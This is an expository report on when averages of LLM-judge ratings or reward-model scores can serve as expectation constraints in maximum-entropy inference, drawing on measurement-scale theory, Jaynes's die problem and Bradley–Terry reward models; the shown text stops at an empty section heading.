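# When an average of judge ratings or reward-model scores can serve as an expectation constraint

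## Scores, averages and the inference drawn from them

Developers and researchers often use a second model to score the quality of a language model's answers. This may be an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to rate an answer, in this report usually with a whole number from 1 to 10. It may also be a *reward model*, which maps a prompt and an answer to one real number and is usually trained on pairs of answers that somebody has compared. Either can produce thousands of scores, and published results frequently give only their average.

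Suppose a results table reports only that a system's answers averaged 7.3 out of 10, and someone deciding whether to use the system wants to know the probability that the next answer will score at least 8. From the average alone, they can conclude only that the probability is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the judge gave 7 to 90% of the answers and 10 to the rest, the average is 7.3 and the probability is 0.1. The average is also 7.3 if the judge gave 8 to 90% of the answers and 1 to the rest, but the probability is then 0.9.

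Getting a single answer requires a rule for choosing among the distributions that fit. The best-known rule, the principle of maximum entropy, selects the most spread-out distribution with the required average, and for 7.3 it gives a probability of about 0.56. Whether to believe that figure depends on what the numbers 1 to 10 mean, so it helps to know how they are produced.

### Where a judge's 7 comes from

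An evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the answer to mark, instructions or a marking scheme, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge generates text in reply, and a short script extracts the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) uses a typical prompt for essays from the Thai bar exam. The judges, including Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, received the question, the official answer, the candidate's answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation. They had to return a tier from 1 to 8, a score from 0 to 10 within that tier's range (half points allowed), and a paragraph of justification.

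A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature governs how the software chooses among them. The bar-exam researchers used temperature 0, so the software always picked the most probable token. At higher temperatures the choice is partly random, so a judge can give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had twelve judges rate answers from a sample of 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. "The probability that the next answer scores at least 8" therefore depends on both the answer the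 system happens to write and the rating the judge happens to give it.

One remedy that Girrbach and colleagues test is to skip the sampling and read the judge's probabilities directly. If p(n) is the probability the judge assigns to the token for the rating n, the score is

S = Σ n · p(n).

If a judge assigns probability 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "8", the score is 7.4. This score is the same on every run and produces fewer ties. But it is already an average over labels (the numbers a judge writes down, as distinct from the quality they are supposed to express) before anyone averages across answers.

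### Scores learned from pairs

A judge can also compare. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a well-known prompt that presents two answers to one question and asks for a verdict of A, B or tie. Reward models learn from verdicts of this sort, whether people or other models supply them. The usual basis is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each item i has a positive strength s_i and beats item j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, s_i = exp(r_i), and calling the two answers y1 and y2 gives

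P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = σ(r1 − r2),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a probability of one half. A lead of 1 means 0.73, and a lead of 2 means 0.88.

To build such a model, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. They run both answers of a pair through it and compute the loss −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r that of the rejected one. If the chosen answer leads by 2 the loss is about 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is about 2.13. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss over all pairs small. Only the difference of the two scores enters, and so a constant c added to both has no effect:

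σ((r1 + c) − (r2 + c)) = σ(r1 − r2).

Adding 100 to every score from a reward model raises an average of 1.3 to 101.3 without changing any preference the model was built to predict. The added constant may even differ between prompts, because the two responses in each training pair share a prompt. This makes an average taken across prompts hard to interpret.

### Entropy and the expectation constraint

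The inference from an average to a distribution needs a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes k = 1, …, n with probabilities p_k, the *entropy* is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k.

It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n outcomes are equally probable. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) Next, attach a number f_k to each outcome. For a judge's ratings f_k is simply k. An *expectation constraint* is the requirement that the distribution give f a stated expected value F:

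Σ p_k f_k = F.

Paul Penfield's 2003 MIT lecture notes, *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, use the example of a restaurant chain that sells a burger meal for $1, a chicken meal for $2 and a fish meal for $3. Customers pay $1.75 on average. This average and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 give two equations for three unknown probabilities, so the probability of fish can be anything from 0 to 0.375. Entropy is greatest when the probabilities are 0.466 for burger, 0.318 for chicken and 0.216 for fish. Penfield argues that any other choice would assume something that nobody knows. No set of probabilities could give an average below $1 or above $3.

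Equal probabilities are not always the natural place to start. Someone may have a *starting distribution* q, for instance the ratings that the same judge gave to earlier systems, and want to depart from it no further than the new average demands. The measure of departure is the *relative entropy*

D(p‖q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k),

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. When q is uniform, D(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so making relative entropy small and making entropy large are the same task. The blog *Probably Random* gives the quantity a concrete meaning: the chance that N rolls of a die with probabilities q show the frequencies p is roughly exp(−N · D(p‖q)). For judges the choice of q is a live matter. Girrbach and colleagues report that two of theirs averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even on answers that the preference data had marked as the worse of a pair, which is a long way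 from a uniform spread.

The solution follows by Lagrange multipliers. To minimise D(p‖q) subject to the two constraints, form

L = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k) − α(Σ p_k − 1) − λ(Σ p_k f_k − F)

and set the derivative with respect to each p_k to zero:

log(p_k / q_k) + 1 − α − λ f_k = 0.

Solving for p_k gives q_k exp(λ f_k) times a factor that is the same for every k. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, that factor is 1/Z(λ), and

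p_k = q_k exp(λ f_k) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ q_k exp(λ f_k).

Differentiating log Z(λ) gives the expected value of f, so the constraint requires d log Z / dλ = F. The second derivative is the variance of f, which is positive unless f takes a single value. The expected value therefore increases with λ, and exactly one λ satisfies the constraint for any F strictly between the smallest and largest f_k among the outcomes that q allows.

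The solution p minimizes D(p′‖q) over all distributions p′ that meet the constraint. Since log(p_k / q_k) = λf_k − log Z, its expected value is λF − log Z under every such p′, including p. Therefore D(p′‖q) = D(p′‖p) + D(p‖q), which is greater than D(p‖q) unless p′ = p.

### Jaynes's die

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who made maximum entropy into a general method of inference, illustrated the method with a dice problem in lectures at Brandeis in 1962. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) quotes the problem in full. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times, and the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. The task is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

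Take q uniform and f_k = k. The solution has the form p_k = x^k / (x + x² + … + x⁶), with x = exp(λ). Requiring an average of 4.5 means that Σ (k − 4.5) x^k = 0. Dividing by x and doubling to clear the fractions leaves

3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0.

The signs of the coefficients change only once, so there is a single positive root, x ≈ 1.449. Its logarithm is λ ≈ 0.371, the value that Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reaches with a numerical root-finder. (Van Enk writes exp(−λk), which reverses the sign of λ and changes nothing else.)

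| Face k | x^k | Probability p_k | k · p_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.449 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 2.100 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 3.044 | 0.114 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 4.411 | 0.165 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 6.393 | 0.240 | 1.199 |
| 6 | 9.265 | 0.347 | 2.085 |
| Sum | 26.663 | 1 | 4.500 |

(The probabilities in the table add to 0.999 because of rounding.)

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, uses a counting argument to justify preferring this distribution to, say, that of a die that shows only fours and fives, half the time each. In M throws, the number of sequences in which face k comes up m_k times is M! / (m_1! … m_6!), and for large M the logarithm of that number, divided by M, approaches the entropy of the frequencies. The frequencies in the table have entropy 1.61, compared with 0.69 for fours and fives alone, so each further throw multiplies the number of sequences that match the table by about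 five, and the number that match the alternative by about two. Jaynes adds that the maximum entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely one to observe if the information put in includes every constraint at work in the experiment, and that a persistent mismatch is a sign that it did not. Critics have denied that an average observed in past throws is a constraint on probabilities at all.

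We can answer the question about the average of 7.3 with the same calculation on ten ratings, again starting from a uniform distribution. This gives λ ≈ 0.238, so each rating is about 1.27 times as probable as the one below it. The ratings 8, 9 and 10 have probabilities 0.145, 0.184 and 0.234, which sum to 0.56.

### Spots and ratings

In that solution, the face values appear in the exponent as well as in the constraint. Each face is 1.449 times as probable as the one below it because neighbouring faces differ by exactly one spot. The probabilities would still depend on the face values under a different measure of spread. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) solves the die problem by maximising logical entropy, 1 − Σ p_k², instead of H. The probabilities then rise in equal steps, from 0.024 for one spot to 0.310 for six when the average is 4.5,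 because the face values are equally spaced.

Averaging makes sense for the spots on a die because they are counts, so adding them over many throws gives a real total, which can be divided by the number of throws. It also makes sense for the restaurant's dollar amounts. It may not make sense for a judge's ratings, because a 7 may mean only "better than 6", in which case there is no reason to assume that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 9 to 10.

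Papers differ on whether to treat judge scores as evenly spaced, and most do not discuss the choice. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) calls its judge's 0–5 score "ordinal", meaning that only the order of the labels counts. On 100 answers that an expert had also marked, the judge gave the expert's exact score 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. These figures are useful evidence of agreement, but they would be the same if the six labels were the letters A to F, so they do not show whether the scores are evenly spaced. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how far to trust a model's output, offers the average score across several judges. Its designers chose to code a five-point scale with equal gaps, as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

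Ratings have been used in the same way to train reward models. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 used a loss with a margin based on how much better the chosen answer was. In his example, the margin is 3 when the chosen answer is rated 5 and the other is rated 2. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the gains from it had shrunk.

Before using an average as an expectation constraint, one has to establish what kind of scale the scores are on, what the constraint requires of that scale, and whether the conclusion still holds when other numbers in the same order replace the labels. The next step for a judge is to check how it uses its labels and what results come from fitting the same data with a model that treats them as ordered categories; for a reward model, it is to check whether scores from different prompts have a common zero. It is worth asking whether the average of a finite sample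 can stand in for an expected value only after these checks. If the scores fail one of them, constraints that need only order may still be available.

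## Deciding what kind of scale the scores are on

Judges rate in whole numbers from 1 to 10 because they are asked to. The squares of those numbers, 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, would have recorded the same order. The arithmetic that the ratings allow depends on which other sets of numbers would have served just as well.

### Stevens's four types and the difference scale

The usual classification of scales comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years, using a scale of loudness as its test case, and ended divided. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defended the loudness scale, which he had helped to devise. He defined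 measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and argued that different rules produce different types of scale. The types differ in their *admissible transformations*, the changes to the numbers that preserve everything the measurement established.

| Scale | What the measurement establishes | Admissible transformations of x | Statistics that become permissible | Example |
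|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one substitution | Number of cases, mode | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any strictly increasing function | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equality of differences | ax + b, with a > 0 | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Equality of ratios | ax, with a > 0 | Standard deviation divided by mean | Length |

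Each type also permits the statistics of the types above it in the table. Stevens's criterion for permitting a statistic is invariance under the changes that the scale type allows. The case at the median stays at the median under every change that preserves order, but a case at the mean is guaranteed to stay at the mean only if the change has the form ax + b.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add the *difference scale*, on which the only admissible change is to add a constant (x + b), so the unit is fixed and the zero is arbitrary. "A's mean is 2 points above B's" therefore stays true under any admissible change on a difference scale, while on an interval scale a change of unit could turn the 2 into 20. They also list the absolute scale, which allows no change, and give counting the people in a room as an example.

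Stevens's quick check is that a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares the values. An engineer who uses a judge's ratings only to pick the best of five answers would make the same pick from the squared ratings, so success at that task is no evidence that the steps between labels are equal.

Stevens was less strict about averages than his table suggests. He wrote that most scales psychologists use are ordinal and that averaging them is improper, but he allowed it "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. The error depends on how unequal the scale's steps are. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table of his that lists raw scores as ordinal and, with a question mark, "standard scores" as interval.

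### Which statements survive a change of numbers

We can use the classification to test individual sentences. The measurement theorist Fred Roberts, quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, calls a statement *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same whenever every scale in it undergoes an admissible transformation. In this technical sense, a false statement can be meaningful. Here is how the test applies to four sentences about systems A and B when the same judge has rated both.

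| Statement | Ordinal | Interval | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean exceeds B's | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A's mean is 7 | no | no | no | no |
| A's median exceeds B's | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A gained twice as much as B | no | yes | yes | yes |

If every rating x becomes ax + b, with a positive, a mean m becomes am + b, so the larger of two means stays larger. The ratio of two gains also stays the same, because b cancels out of each gain and a cancels out of the ratio. On an ordinal scale, that ratio can change, because any relabeling that preserves order is allowed, including squaring positive labels. Suppose an update raises A from 1 to 3 and B from 8 to 9. A gains twice as much as B, but with squared labels A gains 8 and B gains 17, more than twice as much as A.

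"A's mean is 7" fails on all four scales, for the same reason that "Stendhal weighed 150" does in Suppes and Zinnes's example: nobody can check it without knowing the unit. Naming the scale repairs the sentence about Stendhal. For a judge, naming the labels turns it into a sentence about labels, namely that the digits the judge wrote average 7. That may be perfectly true, and it leaves open how good the answers are. (An expectation constraint has this form too, with the labels f_k stated next to the average.)

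With an even number of ratings, the median is usually the average of the middle two, but averaging isn't justified on an ordinal scale. Stevens objected to linear interpolation on ordinal data for this reason. Always taking the lower of the two middle ratings avoids the problem.

If system A always gets a 7, and system B gets a 3 half the time and a 10 half the time, their means are 7 and 6.5, so A is ahead. Squaring the labels changes the means to 49 and (9 + 100)/2 = 54.5, which puts B ahead. The medians reverse too under the usual definition, which averages B's two middle ratings. If the median is instead defined as the lower middle rating, A stays ahead, by 7 to 3 before squaring and 49 to 9 after.

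To see what decides the matter, write f(k) for whatever number replaces the label k. A has the higher mean when

f(7) > (f(3) + f(10)) / 2, that is, when f(7) − f(3) > f(10) − f(7).

So A wins if the step from 3 to 7 is larger than the step from 7 to 10. These steps are 4 and 3 with the original labels, and 40 and 51 with the squares. A scale that establishes only order doesn't determine which step is larger.

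Knowing which steps between scores are larger, but not by how much, would settle the comparison between A and B, but not every comparison of means. Suppes and Zinnes describe such a scale, the *hyperordinal* scale, on which a transformation must preserve the order of the differences as well as the order of the numbers. In their example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 1, 2, 5 and 15, and every larger gap remains larger. Suppose one system always scores 4, while another scores 1 two-thirds of the time and 8 otherwise. The first system has the higher mean before the transformation (4 against 3.33) but the lower mean after it (5 against 5.67).

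### Lord's football numbers

Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service thought the ban on averaging test scores was a mistake. He called it a "libel" in a 1952 report, *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores*, and in 1953 published the parable that critics of Stevens have cited ever since.

In the story, which Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, tells in two pages, a professor teaches his students never to average test scores, and secretly averages them behind a locked door. Guilt drives him into retirement. The university gives him a vending machine full of two-digit cloth numbers to sell to football teams, whose players need them only to be told apart. The freshman team buys 1,600 and complains that they are too low. A statistician across the street, ignoring the professor's protests, computes that all the numbers originally in the machine have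 a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, and that the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. Then

(54.3 − 50.3) / 16.0 × √1600 = 10.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, puts the chance of so large a value in random sampling below 1 in 100, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. When the professor objects that these are not even ordinal numbers, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws more than a billion samples himself, and only two of them have means further from 54.3 than the freshmen's.

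The arithmetic is right and the conclusion is useful, though the numbers look nominal. In *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, Bennett (1954) replied that the teams were quarrelling over whether their numbers were high or low, which has nothing to do with identifying players. Arbitrary symbols on the shirts would have identified the players equally well, and nobody could have complained of getting low ones.

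Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, take this further by asking what the statistician measured. Since his conclusion is about the machine, they answer that he measured its bias toward low numbers. They imagine many machines with different amounts of bias and combine two by drawing from each in turn. If the machines have means μ_a and μ_b, the combination has mean ½μ_a + ½μ_b. They then check that the machines satisfy several axioms: the machines have a consistent order; order doesn't matter when combining two machines; combining a machine with an equally biased one changes nothing; if a is above b, then a combined with c is above b combined with c; and combining ab with cd gives the same result as combining ac with bd. Two further axioms ensure that there are enough machines and that none is infinitely biased. A known theorem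 then shows that any two numerical representations φ and φ′ of the bias satisfy φ′ = αφ + β with α positive. The mean is therefore an interval measure of bias, so the statistician was following Stevens's rule.

This answers Lord, but it helps less with ratings than it may appear to. Zand Scholten and Borsboom start by ordering the machines by their means. Ordering them by the mean of the squared numbers would satisfy the same axioms, since combining two machines averages those means too, but it would produce a different interval scale. This hardly matters for cloth numbers, because the freshmen cared about the numerals on their shirts. For systems A and B from the example above, the two orders disagree, and we can't tell from the labels alone which one follows the quality of the answers.

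Lord's test carries over to judges in one respect. An engineer can compare the average ratings of two systems to test whether the ratings plausibly came from the same distribution, and a large enough gap shows that the judge rates the systems differently. The gap alone doesn't show that the system with the higher average gives better answers, because that is a question about another property. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, Lord accepted something close to this in a 1954 follow-up, where he agreed that an unambiguous conclusion about an ordinal property, independent of the scale, calls for nonparametric methods. They found only three citations of the follow-up.

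### Does the type belong to the data or to the question?

Forty years after Lord, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) made a broader attack in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, denying that scale type is an attribute of data. In their example, guests at a reception for statisticians received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and number 126 won. One guest compared 126 with her own number to check whether she had won (a nominal use), then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room (a ratio use). Another guest, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had come too early (an ordinal use). Had he known how regularly people arrived, he could have used the gap of 70 to estimate how much later to come (an interval use).

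Velleman and Wilkinson find Stevens's scale types a poor fit in other ways. Percentages stop at 0 and 100, so even adding a constant can produce meaningless values. A trimmed mean drops equal shares of the lowest and highest values. It is the mean with no trimming and the median with almost half trimmed from each end, but Stevens's table doesn't cover the cases in between. They also repeat Norman Anderson's point that two valid interval scales for one process, such as its duration and its speed, can give different results. Suppose one program takes 1 minute on one task and 4 on the next, while another takes 2 minutes on each. The second has the shorter average time, 2 minutes against 2.5, but the first has the higher average speed, 0.625 tasks per minute against 0.5.

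The statistician John Tukey raised the objection most relevant to judges. If an instrument's calibration errors vary along its range, its readings are not strictly on an interval scale, but if the errors are small, reducing the readings to ranks discards much of their information. A judge's steps might likewise be nearly equal, and how close to equal they need to be depends on the conclusion. In the example, if the four steps from 3 to 7 are one size and the three from 7 to 10 are another, A stays ahead until the upper steps are more than a third larger than the lower ones. Tukey's argument therefore supports averaging only when there is some evidence about the size of the distortion.

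Zand Scholten and Borsboom do not see the raffle ticket as an objection. In modern measurement theory, scale type depends on both a property and the numbers that represent it, and the same numbers can represent several properties. In practice, the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Velleman and Wilkinson want analysts to compute freely and then ask whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale their conclusion requires. Zand Scholten and Borsboom want researchers to commit to a property and a scale type, give plausible arguments for them, and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice of numbers.

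Someone has to state what property the ratings measure. If a contract pays a supplier one dollar per rating point, the ratings are amounts of money and their average is an average payment. If the ratings are supposed to express quality, using their average requires evidence that equal steps in the ratings correspond to equal steps in quality.

### What it takes to establish an interval scale

*Representational measurement theory* describes what that evidence would be. It starts with a set of things and the observable relations among them, such as minerals and which of them scratches which. The first task is to find numbers with matching relations. Suppes, in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, describes this as showing that the phenomena and the numbers have the same structure. The second task is to find which other numbers would match equally well. If all the successful assignments differ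 only by a transformation of the form ax + b, the scale is an interval scale. Suppes and Zinnes stress that the assigned numbers alone cannot determine the scale type, so even a large set of ratings is not enough to establish it.

The obvious relation for judges is "this answer is better than that one", which gives only an order. A scale with equal steps requires more, such as comparisons of differences. Suppes and Zinnes mention a listener who reports whether the difference in pitch between two sounds is no greater than the difference between two others. Similarly, one could ask a judge whether answer b improves on a by more than d improves on c. Because differences add, the replies would have to meet a condition: if the step from a to b is at least as large as the step from a′ to b′, and the step from b to c is at least as large as the step from b′ to c′, then the step from a to c must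 be at least as large as the step from a′ to c′. If a judge systematically broke this rule, no scale of differences could represent its replies.

Passing the test with a handful of answers would still not be enough. Changing the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 to 1, 2, 5, 15 preserves every comparison of differences, but the change does not have the form ax + b. If the items form a series with equal gaps, only changes of that form preserve the comparisons. For a ten-point rating, that means showing that all nine steps between neighbouring labels represent equal differences in quality.

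Comparisons between items can also establish the scale type, without direct judgements of differences. Stevens asked for an operation that determines when intervals are equal, but Suppes and Zinnes care only about how much freedom the relations leave in assigning scores, however indirect those relations are. If the frequencies with which items beat each other satisfy the Bradley–Terry equations, they fix the scores up to an added constant, so the scores are on a difference scale. A trained reward model may not meet this condition.

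People can trust a kitchen scale without doing any of this because somebody has already checked that its readings agree with a properly established measurement of mass. Suppes and Zinnes call an instrument without such backing a "pseudopointer", and they give mental tests and questionnaires as examples. They don't call the readings worthless, since psychologists use them so widely. An uncalibrated LLM judge is also a pseudopointer.

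The psychologist Joel Michell has complained for decades that his colleagues build tests for attributes such as ability without first testing whether those attributes are quantitative, which is an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Stevens's broad definition of measurement made this easier, because under it following any consistent rule counts as measurement of some sort. Zand Scholten and Borsboom grant that researchers can almost never reach firm conclusions about scale type, and they warn that requiring such conclusions first would stop psychological research. That is a good reason to let research on judges continue with provisional assumptions, but a probability computed by assuming that scores are equally spaced is still no more reliable than that assumption.

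### Scale types in recent work on AI

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, finds that people who evaluate AI rarely engage with measurement theory, and proposes that they define their scales and state each scale's type. His example maps AI systems, ordered by "is at least as capable as", to the real numbers, ordered by ≥. By itself this gives an ordinal scale, because applying any strictly increasing function to the numbers preserves their order, so averaging the scores would need a richer relation between systems.

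Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, make a much stronger claim. They have a language model read test questions and rate, from 0 to 5 and above, how much each one demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They treat these levels as ratio scales in Stevens's sense. To calibrate them, they estimate the proportion p of the world's population that would answer a question correctly and define its difficulty as

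L = −log_B p.

With base B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. The formula has the ratio form as a function of p, because difficulty is zero when everyone succeeds and changing the base multiplies all difficulties by the same constant.

The zero point depends on which formula is used. The framework that Romero and colleagues build on used a rule of thumb, L = log_B(√B / p), which equals ½ − log_B p and is half a unit higher than the new formula gives. Two questions with difficulties 1 and 2 under the new formula have 1.5 and 2.5 under the old one, so the second is twice as difficult only under the new formula. A ratio scale does not allow adding a constant such as ½, but doing so leaves differences unchanged, which is enough for comparing means.

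The language model, however, assigns levels from a rubric and the text of the question, so the gap between its 3 and its 4 may not be as large as −log_B p would require. Anyone with human success rates for the same questions can check this by plotting them against the assigned levels and seeing whether each step up the scale divides p by the same factor. A judge's rating of "quality" from 1 to 10 usually has no such outside quantity to check it against.

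## What a mean constraint requires of the scale

A judge's ratings may be only ordinal if there is no outside quantity to check them against. An expectation constraint on them can still be correct as a statement about the labels the judge wrote down. Treating an average of 7.3 as a measure of the answers' quality, however, requires each step on the scale to represent the same difference in quality.

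### Labels and quality

Write p_k for the share of answers that get the label k. The average then gives one equation about the ten shares:

p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + … + 10p_10 = 7.3.

This equation holds on interval and ordinal scales, and even when the numbers are only names. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, the mean of 54.3 is determined by how many pieces of cloth in the vending machine carry each number.

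A correct mean constraint can still lead to a bad guess about the distribution, because very different distributions can have the same mean. Lord mentions that the machine held 2,681,793,401,686,191 copies of the number 69 and six of the number 68. Someone who knew only the mean and maximised entropy over the numbers from 0 to 99 would give 68 and 69 probabilities within 1% of each other, even though 69 was more than 400 trillion times as common in the machine.

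For the second reading, let v_k be the average quality, in some chosen unit, of the answers that get label k. Expected quality is then Σ v_k p_k, whereas the mean label is Σ k p_k. Suppose quality means needing little repair, and an editor spends 30 minutes on an answer rated 4, 20 on a 7 and none on a 10. A system that always gets a 7 needs 20 minutes of repair per answer, while one that gets a 4 half the time and a 10 otherwise averages 15 minutes, though both have a mean label of 7. The mean label would determine the mean repair time here only if a 7 took 15 minutes, halfway between the times for a 4 and a 10.

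We can see exactly where equal spacing comes in by writing the mean in terms of thresholds. An answer rated k reaches k − 1 of the nine thresholds 2, 3, …, 10, so

mean label = 1 + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + … + P(at least 10).

Putting v_k in place of k turns the steps in quality into weights:

mean quality = v_1 + (v_2 − v_1) P(at least 2) + … + (v_10 − v_9) P(at least 10).

In the mean label, all nine weights are 1. Turning 7.3 into a statement about expected quality therefore requires showing that the nine steps in quality are equal, so that v_k = αk + β and expected quality is 7.3α + β. But v_k is the average quality of the particular answers rated k. If a judge's 7s for one system are better answers than its 7s for another, the two systems need different values of v_7, and equal steps for the first system would not imply equal steps for the second.

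Zand Scholten and Borsboom require that the scale type be claimed for the same property that the conclusion is about. This rule settles most cases. The conclusion that the next answer has a 0.56 probability of getting an 8 or more is about labels, so the scale type of quality doesn't affect whether the constraint behind it is true. But inferring how quality is distributed from an expected quality of 7.3 requires the nine steps of the scale to be equal, because that conclusion is about quality itself.

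### Changing the zero and the unit

Suppose someone replaces each value f_k by g_k = a·f_k + b, with a positive, and replaces the required average c by ac + b. For any distribution p,

Σ p_k g_k = a Σ p_k f_k + b,

because the p_k sum to 1. The left side equals ac + b exactly when Σ p_k f_k = c, so the old and new constraints admit the same distributions. The relative entropy D(p‖q) depends on p and q but not on f. Minimising it over the same set with the same starting distribution gives the same solution, which completes the proof.

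The formula for the solution shows what happens to a and b:

q_k exp(λ f_k) = q_k exp((λ/a) g_k) · exp(−λb/a).

The last factor is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The multiplier for the new numbers is λ/a. The biologist Steven Frank makes the same argument for continuous distributions in *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014), where he says that maximum entropy distributions are invariant to affine transformations, those of the form a·f + b.

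For example, suppose an engineer converts ratings from 1–10 to 0–1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9. The average of 7.3 becomes 0.7 and λ goes from 0.238 to 2.14, but the probability of each label does not change. The proof requires only that a is not zero, so it also covers reversed labels. If the judge had counted faults, writing 11 − k instead of k, the average would be 3.7 and λ would be −0.238, with the same probabilities.

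None of this is evidence that ratings are on an interval scale, because the proof works equally well for the numbers on football jerseys. Zand Scholten and Borsboom note in a footnote that a scale type guarantees that results survive its admissible transformations, but the converse does not hold.

### Changing everything except the order

Squaring the labels preserves their order, but the proof then fails at its first step. A system that always gets a 7 and one that gets a 4 half the time and a 10 otherwise both have a mean label of 7, but their mean squared labels are 49 and (16 + 100)/2 = 58. The mean label alone therefore does not determine the mean squared label, which is the value needed on the right-hand side of the new constraint.

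If the mean label is 7.3, the mean squared label can be anywhere from 53.5, when 70% of the ratings are 7 and the rest are 8, to 70.3, when 70% are 10 and the rest are 1. Squaring the mean gives 53.29, which is below that minimum, so no set of whole-number ratings with a mean of 7.3 has that mean square.

Squaring is typical in this respect. Take any three labels i < j < l with values f_i < f_j < f_l, and choose t so that

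f_j = t·f_i + (1 − t)·f_l.

Suppose a system that always gets label j has the same mean as one that gets label i with probability t and label l otherwise. If we change the labels' values from f to g, the two means stay equal only if g_j = t·g_i + (1 − t)·g_l, so the three points (f, g) must lie on a straight line. If this holds for every three labels, all the points lie on one line and g = af + b. Recodings of this form are therefore the only ones under which the old mean always determines the new one, and those with a > 0 are the admissible transformations of an interval scale.

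This problem doesn't arise with only two labels, because any two points lie on a line. The average of pass/fail verdicts determines the share of passes, no matter which two different numbers stand for pass and fail. If fail is 1 and pass is 2, an average of 1.7 means 70% passed.

### Choosing the constraint to suit the scale

Knowledge about a scale can also guide the choice of what to average. Frank and Smith (2010), in *Measurement Invariance, Entropy, and Probability*, propose including information about the scale of measurement in the maximum entropy calculation. In their example, a ruler the length of a hand works well for objects in an office, where differences in length are informative. It is useless for the distances to galaxies, where an observer can determine only ratios, such as one galaxy being twice as far away as another.

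To put this into the constraint, they look for a function T whose mean should be held fixed. If a change from x to G(x) loses no information, T must satisfy

T(x) = γ + δ·T(G(x))

for some constants γ and δ. By the proof above, measurements in x and in G(x) then lead to the same distribution. Where only ratios matter, raising every measurement to a power c loses nothing, and T(x) = log x meets the condition because log(x^c) = c·log x. Holding the mean logarithm fixed gives a power law, in which probability is proportional to y^(−λ). Holding the mean of y fixed gives an exponential distribution, proportional to exp(−λy), which has much thinner tails.

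In his later paper, Frank observes that allowing more changes G leaves fewer functions T. If G may be any change of zero and unit, as on an interval scale, his answer is the linear scale, which means constraining the ordinary mean. If G may be any increasing function, as on an ordinal scale, no strictly increasing T is left. One such G leaves 1 and 10 unchanged but moves 5 to 5.5. The condition at 1 and 10 forces δ = 1 and γ = 0, so at 5 the condition becomes T(5) = T(5.5), which is impossible for a strictly increasing function.

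On a difference scale, where only adding a constant is admissible, both the ordinary mean and the mean of exp(βx) satisfy Frank's condition. The second does because adding c to every x only multiplies exp(βx) by exp(βc). For a reward model that satisfies the Bradley–Terry equations, one analyst could therefore constrain the average score r and another the average strength exp(r). Their results would generally differ, although adding the same constant to every score would change neither. Since the scale type permits both constraints, an analyst has to choose on other grounds, normally according to which average is known.

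### Two averages from one histogram

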